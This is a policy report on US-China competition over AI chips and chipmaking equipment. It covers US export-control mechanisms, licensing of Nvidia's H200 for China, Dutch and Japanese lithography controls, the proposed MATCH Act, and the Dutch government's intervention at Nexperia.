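# Middle powers and regional partners in US-China competition over AI and semiconductors

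## Who makes AI chips, and how American export rules reach other countries

The United States and China have the world's two largest artificial intelligence industries, and their governments compete over the specialised chips that run AI. American companies design the best of these chips but mostly do not make them. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies supply the machines, the factories, the memory and many of the materials. Countries in the Gulf and Southeast Asia host data centres or lie on the routes chips travel, and China refines most of the minerals that everyone else uses. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most capable chips, and the means of making them, out of China. It can do this only if companies in third countries comply, which it secures largely through law.

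### From design to data centre

The H200 is a processor that the Californian company Nvidia released in 2024. It is now two generations behind Nvidia's best, but American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 deciding who could buy it. Its successors follow much the same route to market.

The United States has its largest lead in chip design. Nvidia's engineers design its chips with electronic design automation software, which a handful of mainly American companies sell. In November 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for a single quarter, up 110% on the year before. Its main Chinese rival, Huawei, was due to produce about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. That is less than 1% of the computing capacity its US competitors produce, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* by the Georgetown University researcher Bresnick (2026).

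Lithography machines then use light to project the design onto a disc of silicon, layer after layer. A shorter wavelength allows smaller transistors. ASML of the Netherlands builds all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the H200. Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced logic-chip capacity in 2019, and South Korea had the rest. TSMC has since opened plants abroad. China has not closed the gap. Generations of chip manufacturing are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*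 finds that TSMC's capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC.

AI processors need fast access to data, so the H200 carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the HBM market, and Micron of the United States has the other 15%. HBM supply is probably China's tightest bottleneck in making AI chips. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many of the dies work and how much capacity goes to AI. But those chips also need HBM, which US rules bar from sale to China, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has yet to show that it can mass-produce a substitute.

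TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory on a single base, and does it mainly in Taiwan. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build most of the world's AI servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere.

The servers end up in data centres, where the United States again leads. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Rhodium cite, estimated that in April 2025 the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. US firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The United States also leads in private investment, with $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

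AI researchers are spread more evenly. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China. Nearly half of all top-tier researchers had earned their first degree in China. These counts are several years old, and the Chinese share was rising quickly.

China is strong at both ends of the supply chain. By Rhodium's count, it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, and it has spare electricity. By 2030 it could power 280 gigawatts of data centres filled with American hardware, more than double the projected US figure. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so with them the same power supply would match only roughly 110 gigawatts of American hardware, but a lack of power still will not hold China back.

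### Middle powers and the control of networks

In this report, a middle power is a state that cannot match the United States or China in AI but holds an asset, market or position that both must take into account. The Netherlands is the clearest example. A regional partner is a state whose location, factories, minerals, energy or ports the United States relies on, with or without a defence treaty. Many countries are both. Malaysia, for example, has no alliance with the United States, but its data centres and ports matter to American policy, and its government can use them to bargain.

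These countries matter because the American lead depends partly on them. Rhodium treats the United States, the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and a few others as one bloc, and finds that the bloc dominates nearly every step of chipmaking, though no member does so alone. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all AI technology, from minerals to applications.

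The standard explanation of why a single supplier in such a chain gives a government power comes from "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observed that newcomers to a global network connect to whoever already has the most connections, so traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Economists, by contrast, had often treated trade as mutual dependence, in which neither side would hurt the other because each could be hurt in return. Farrell and Newman's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

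Most of the chip industry's physical hubs are outside the United States, in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, Hsinchu in Taiwan and the suburbs of Seoul in South Korea. Washington still has leverage over them because US export law applies to American inputs even when they are used abroad. ASML's machines contain American components, and TSMC's factories use American tools to make chips designed with American software.

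### How a US licence requirement reaches a foreign company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export control system. Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a given country or buyer. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS also publishes the standards it uses to review applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. Much of the debate over chip policy has been about whether to move a product from one of these standards to the other.

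The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Because a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, which extended the restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

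None of this would touch a Dutch machine if American law stopped at American goods. Two doctrines carry it further.

The first is the de minimis threshold, which brings a foreign-made product under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most goods going to China. ASML assembles the NXT:1980i, a DUV machine, in the Netherlands. If one sold for $60 million and contained $9 million of controlled American parts (both figures are invented), the American share would be 15%, and ASML could ship it to Shanghai without a US licence. In October 2023, however, BIS cut the threshold to zero for machines of this class bound for factories that make advanced chips, unless the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. Any controlled American component then brought the machine under US rules, so ASML needed a US licence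 to send it to such a factory in China. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the model to its own control list and took over licensing.

The second doctrine, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. AI processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan and HBM made in South Korea fall under it because the factories use American tools. The version for advanced computing chips now applies to every destination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

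Both doctrines apply to objects, which for years left a gap for remote access. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre without breaking US export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to Bresnick, ByteDance and Alibaba have trained language models this way.

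### US policy towards China since October 2022

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more manufacturing equipment, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Biden's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have put chip sales to most of the world under a tiered licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

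Donald Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened export rules. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had built to fit the earlier limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the much stronger H200 could also go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put that decision into effect the following month (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

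The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moves the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance", which combines its speed with the precision of its arithmetic, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that American customers will face no delay and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment on US soil.

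That last condition matters for tariffs because a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can leave for China. At the same time, the administration raised tariffs on chips of the same performance class to 25%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The delay was partly due to Beijing, which required its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing admitted the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and most of the chips that the US allowed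 each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips after sales of $2.4 billion. That is about 2% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in its latest quarter.

Two days later the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence files in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could also buy AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals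 for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also stresses that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they show how many chips Washington was willing to let companies sell. The total approved in those six months was more than Huawei was due to make of its newest processor in a year.

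Supporters of selling chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese companies reliant on American chips, while a ban sends their business to Huawei and funds its research. Bresnick thinks this misreads China's leaders, who decided over a decade ago that depending on foreign chips was a strategic weakness. Even if Washington paused the controls, they would know it could reimpose them. They will subsidise their own industry either way, so sales add computing power now without keeping China dependent later. In this view, controls only delay China, but the delay is worthwhile.

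The Chinese government says that Washington abuses the idea of national security to hold back China's development. It can also point out that a firm that planned around the H20 chip would have lost its supplier in April 2025 and regained it in July, with nothing to prevent another reversal. Beijing has told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, which on this view is a sensible precaution.

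Events in 2026 did not fully support either American camp. Beijing's rationing of the H200 is hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips. It also suggests that China's leaders wanted the chips less urgently than Bresnick's account implies, or at least that they put their own manufacturers first.

A third view holds that both camps overrate hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread, that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that the gains from AI go to whoever spreads it through an economy fastest. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly competitive models under the controls. But Rhodium reports that China's leading developers still name scarce compute as a core constraint, so the controls do seem to limit them, even if they have not kept China far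 from the frontier. Chatham House's objection to Washington's shifting policy is harder to answer, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead, and the US position has changed several times within a single investment cycle.

The rules changed again on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which closes much of the rental gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know it will supply a large volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 each. There is no de minimis allowance, and linked data centres count as one. Systems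 that recommend products or social-media posts are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that lawfully sold chips will be diverted to a forbidden user. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

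As of early December 2026, BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for Nvidia's newer chips if the buyer is Chinese, wherever that buyer operates. It reviews exports of the H200 and equivalent chips from the United States case by case, and it still restricts HBM and advanced chipmaking equipment. The newest obligations fall mostly on companies outside the United States and China. BIS has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may consider penalties including import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

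## The Netherlands and Japan: the machines that make chips

Huawei can produce AI processors despite US export controls because Chinese factories own foreign lithography machines. China relies on 343 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for its advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026), and Chinese-made replacements are not yet ready for production. Dutch and Japanese rules keep the newest equipment out of China but still allow some older machines and repairs. In 2026 the US Congress took up the MATCH Act, a bill that would close both gaps whether or not the two governments agree.

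### How older machines print advanced chips

ASML sold 48 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and 279 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2025, on total revenue of €32.7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The most important DUV machines for advanced chips are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image. Nikon is the only other established supplier of immersion machines. Canon makes simpler lithography machines for less demanding chip layers.

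Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, makes equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material before exposure and develops the image afterwards. It also makes tools that deposit thin films on wafers and etch patterns into them, competing with the US companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. It does not make the lithography machines that carry out the exposure.

The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends on its wavelength and its lens:

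half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the printing process but cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. If k is 0.27, the half-pitch is about 39 nanometres, so lines can repeat about every 77 nanometres. The name of the "7-nanometre" generation no longer matches any real dimension, and the finest wires in those chips repeat about every 40 nanometres.

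Chipmakers get around this limit by patterning the same layer more than once. A factory can print every second line, etch those, then print the lines in between. It can also print one set of lines, deposit a film on their sides and remove the originals, which leaves two thin lines in place of each thick one. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone in 2018. SMIC did the same for the processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023.

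Every extra pass takes machine time and more etching and deposition, so Tokyo Electron's tools matter as well as ASML's. The passes must also line up to within a nanometre or two, an accuracy called overlay, and errors reduce the share of chips that work. EUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print such features in one exposure, but ASML has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips by using repeated passes, but at a higher cost and with more waste than TSMC.

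The machines also need constant servicing. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in their customers' factories to calibrate tools and replace parts. The laser that produces the light in a DUV machine, for example, wears out, and its replacement usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Some experts think that China's advanced tools would all stop working within a year without such servicing. A ban on new sales would leave the 343 machines running, so the debate over repairs is at least as important as the one over exports.

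### How the Dutch and Japanese controls developed

The Dutch government made its first important decision in 2019, when it let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China expire after American lobbying. ASML could still ship DUV machines there. The American controls of October 2022 barred US companies from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection tools, had to withdraw staff almost at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could stay.

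American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. Japan acted first, requiring licences from 23 July 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Japanese rule does not mention China, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries and regions to which exports face a lighter procedure. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's more precise immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards.

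Both governments later expanded their export controls. The Netherlands took over licensing of the older NXT:1980i, then added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan added certain electron microscopes and other chip technologies in 2024. The United States in turn exempted both countries when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

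American export rules are still stricter than Dutch and Japanese ones in two ways. If a Chinese factory makes advanced chips, an American company needs a licence to send it almost anything. Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict a list of particular machines, so a company can still sell unlisted equipment to the same factory. According to ChinaTalk, American companies also may not service tools at these factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, including tools they could no longer sell there.

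### What the MATCH Act of April 2026 would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April with bipartisan support. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill. Both bills can cover the Netherlands and Japan without naming them. The House bill applies to every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes the covered equipment and is not a "country of concern" such as China, Russia or Iran.

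The bill covers equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It also lists tools that are covered whether or not they meet that test, including all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The bill would therefore remove the distinction between more and less precise machines that the 2023 Dutch rule was based on. The list also includes cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, and some equipment for stacking chips.

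The bill calls for "countrywide controls" on covered equipment, which would require a licence for sales and servicing anywhere in China, with a policy of refusing every application. Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt. The exemption matters to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have plants there.

The bill sets stricter rules for "covered facilities", which could receive no applicable item, even one that was not on the equipment list. These facilities are Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and any site that certain companies own, control or direct. The bill's findings name 15 such companies. Five are chipmakers or chip designers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The other ten supply equipment, among them NAURA, AMEC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines. The findings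 express the opinion of Congress and are not binding, but the definitions later in the bill are. The definitions cover Huawei and Hua Hong by name, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law, and all Chinese toolmakers as a class. They also cover partners in joint ventures and research agreements.

Once the bill becomes law, the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories, and would have to open talks with allied governments immediately. By day 150, they would have to either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect or list the countries that have not. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.

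If a country is still on the list, the United States would impose the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over covered equipment leaving that country or restricting the American components inside it. It would also refuse to permit servicing at covered facilities. The bill covers any foreign machine that contains any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. According to ChinaTalk, a company that ignored the rules would risk fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology.

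Allies could get the American controls lifted by adopting their own. If an ally later weakened its controls, Washington would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

### The scaled-back version and the defence bill

American and foreign companies objected, and Baumgartner replaced his text within three weeks. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the basic mechanism but gives allies more time and softens the rules on servicing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

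| | Bill of 2 April | Substitute of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of immersion DUV machines to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Countrywide control | No automatic countrywide control |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial |
| Chinese companies | 15 named in the findings, two of them also in the binding text | None named; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC covered by reference to an earlier law |
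| Duration | Five years | Five years |

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) describes the countrywide restriction on immersion machines as new, and it is probably the most important provision to survive. Chinese toolmakers also remain covered as a class. The change on servicing may matter more than it looks, because an ally could satisfy the substitute by requiring licences for repairs and granting many of them. But the substitute also lists more ways for Washington to act against a country that does not comply, including ending allied toolmakers' current exemptions. It also orders officials to consider whether components such as DUV light sources are chokepoints in their own right. If they decided light sources were, Cymer and Gigaphoton could lose their Chinese business even where ASML kept some of its own.

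The bill's supporters then attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. By late August it was in the Senate's version, and three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep it (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and suggested that it might be delayed until 2027.

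Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December with the MATCH Act in it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Joe Biden, told them that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. As of 9 December the act was not law. The House could vote on the defence bill within days, but the Senate also has to pass it and the president has to sign it.

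### The case for the act

The bill's sponsors argue that the present arrangement punishes American companies without stopping China. When Lam Research, an American company, cannot sell an etching tool to a Chinese factory, Japan's Tokyo Electron may be able to supply one instead, a substitution known as backfill. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, promises "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*.

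The argument is stronger against Japan than against the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms in etching and deposition, but ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so restricting it would not return sales to any American firm. The substitute also dropped the automatic countrywide control on cryogenic etching tools, a market where Lam and Tokyo Electron compete, although it would still prohibit sales to covered factories.

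On lithography, supporters argue instead that China depends on foreign machines. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls DUV machines the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast says that China cannot make its own chips without foreign tools, and probably will not be able to for years. On this view, it makes little sense to deny China Nvidia's best processors while helping Chinese factories build substitutes.

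Supporters also deny that the bill is sudden. Successive administrations have negotiated with both allies since 2022, and the bill gives the allies several more months. A statute would also appeal to people who distrust the Trump administration on China, because a president could not trade the controls away in a summit deal, though officials could still enforce them loosely.

A ban on servicing might not work as well as its supporters hope. According to ChinaTalk, most of the engineers who maintain ASML and Tokyo Electron tools in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised dealers already sell other components, but nobody seems to know how long the machines would last with these parts.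 A gradual loss of output seems more likely than a sudden stop, but even that could hurt, since multiple patterning leaves little tolerance for worn or poorly aligned tools.

### The Dutch and European case against it

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding its export controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own controls, and he travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and, given the agreements already in place, unnecessary. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, similarly said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Commission can lend political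 support, but member states issue the licences, so the pressure falls on the Dutch government.

This objection is serious whether or not the controls are a good idea. A Dutch government could agree with every item on the American list and still not want Congress to set its deadline for adopting them. Past practice somewhat weakens the objection, since the Netherlands and Japan have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction in some cases, such as the smuggling of banned tools through third countries.

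In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both used national rules to control equipment outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 states on which goods with military uses to control. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore overstates the difficulty when it argues that neither country can do this. It is more convincing when it warns that new rules would take time and political effort in both countries, and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier ones. For these reasons, a deadline of 150 days looks unrealistic. The 240 days in the substitute are easier to defend, though still short.

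ASML publicly opposed the bill in December. It fears knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*. Memory is the clearest example. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's equipment, and according to CSIS, memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. If the two companies produced less, buyers elsewhere would probably pay more. For the bill's supporters, however, holding back CXMT is part of the purpose, because China is short of high-bandwidth memory.

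ASML would also lose sales. Published figures for its Chinese business differ because they cover different years. China provided about 14% of ASML's revenue in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, when Chinese customers were buying ahead of possible new restrictions and ASML was filling a backlog of their orders. CSIS gives 27% for 2025. The "about one-fifth" in IO+ is undated, but it matches the roughly 20% that ASML told investors in January to expect for 2026. Some reports give higher figures, such as 41% for 2024, because they count machine sales but not servicing.

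The 2025 share is about €8.8 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. Soon after the bill appeared, the investment research firm Morningstar gave a lower estimate of €5 billion to €7 billion. Morningstar also thinks ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers because demand is so strong. If so, the immediate loss would be modest. ASML could not replace lost servicing income in the same way, because the machines it services are already installed in China.

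### Japan's position

Japan has more commercial exposure than the Netherlands but has been less visible in the dispute. China accounted for around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML's in any year except perhaps 2024. Nikon could also lose sales of immersion lithography machines. Yet the Japanese government appears to have run no campaign of public statements and ministerial visits comparable to the Dutch one. CSIS says both governments tightened their controls discreetly, partly to limit Chinese retaliation, and Tokyo seems to have remained more discreet than The Hague.

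Japan's formal position since 2023 has been that its controls aim to prevent military use of Japanese technology and do not single out any country. The MATCH Act would require a list of forbidden Chinese factories, which would be hard to reconcile with that position. Japan would also have to restrict servicing, which it now allows. Yet it may have less reason than the Netherlands to keep fighting the bill. The substitute text removed the automatic control on cryogenic etching tools but not the one on ASML's immersion machines. In etching and deposition, the same rules would apply to both Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

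### Do restrictions speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Opponents of the act say it would help China's toolmakers by removing their best competitors. CSIS argues that continued sales preserve Western leverage, and that each new restriction shortens the period in which China still needs foreign machines. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic tool. Once restrictions block those purchases, the domestic supplier gains a customer, revenue and a working factory in which to find its tools' faults.

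But China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the export controls. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE was founded in 2002, and Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. CSIS reports that in December 2025 China introduced a rule requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. American pressure may have encouraged the rule, but it pushes out foreign toolmakers even when their governments let them sell, so lifting the controls would not keep the Chinese market open to them indefinitely.

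Progress has also varied widely between types of tool. Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and their makers might struggle to produce enough of them, according to ChinaTalk. In lithography, domestic production meets only about 1% of China's needs. The difficulty of the technology seems to explain this pattern better than restrictions do. If restrictions were the main cause of progress, lithography should have advanced fastest, because China has never been able to buy an EUV machine and has faced limits on immersion machines since 2023.

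Even so, China shows signs of progress. Press reports in December 2025 said former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. In October 2026 Chiu wrote that leading Chinese chipmakers might receive a domestic immersion machine before the end of the year. After delivery, a factory would still have to make the machine run reliably and print layers that line up with those from other tools.

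Chiu reverses the opponents' argument, contending that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's progress in immersion lithography. This is plausible, because a factory whose ASML machines run well can more easily test a domestic one beside them and compare the results. The MATCH Act is also meant to slow Chinese toolmakers directly by denying them foreign components. Critics of the bill tend to discuss how restricting finished machines creates demand for Chinese alternatives, but not how restricting components makes those alternatives harder to build.

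Reactions in China do not suggest that its chip industry expects to benefit. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade", and in July Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Trivium China's *Why China's chip industry fears the MATCH Act* (2026), a ByteDance policy specialist published an article in June on why the industry sees the act as a major threat. Toolmakers, however, may quietly welcome a measure that chipmakers fear.

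New restrictions would probably speed up the switch to Chinese tools in etching and deposition, where usable products exist. In lithography, China would more likely lose several years of output before domestic machines could fill the gap. That estimate depends heavily on the first Chinese immersion machines. If they work well in a factory in 2027, ASML's position will be much less useful for putting pressure on China, whatever Congress decides.

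## Chinese pressure on America's partners: Nexperia and rare earths

Dutch and Japanese companies depend on China for supplies as well as sales. In October 2025 China restricted exports from the Chinese plant of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, and carmakers in Europe, Asia and North America began to run short of parts. In 2026 China cut off Japan's supply of several metals used in chipmaking tools, magnets and weapons. Over the same period it suspended many of its controls on the United States.

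### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics, not for AI. Its factories in Germany and Britain print circuits on silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia allowed to resume exports from China following Trump-Xi talks*.

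That listing did not cover Nexperia until the Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 (*BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). Nexperia had 60 days before American firms would have to stop supplying it with restricted technology. The company called the rule "too broad and too heavy-handed" and planned to appeal (van Gerven, *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*, 2025).

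The next day the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Karremans told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He denied that the state had taken control of Nexperia, since the order gave the state only a supervisor's veto.

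On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for disputes over company management, to investigate. Six days later the court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The court's explanation, Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*, states that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

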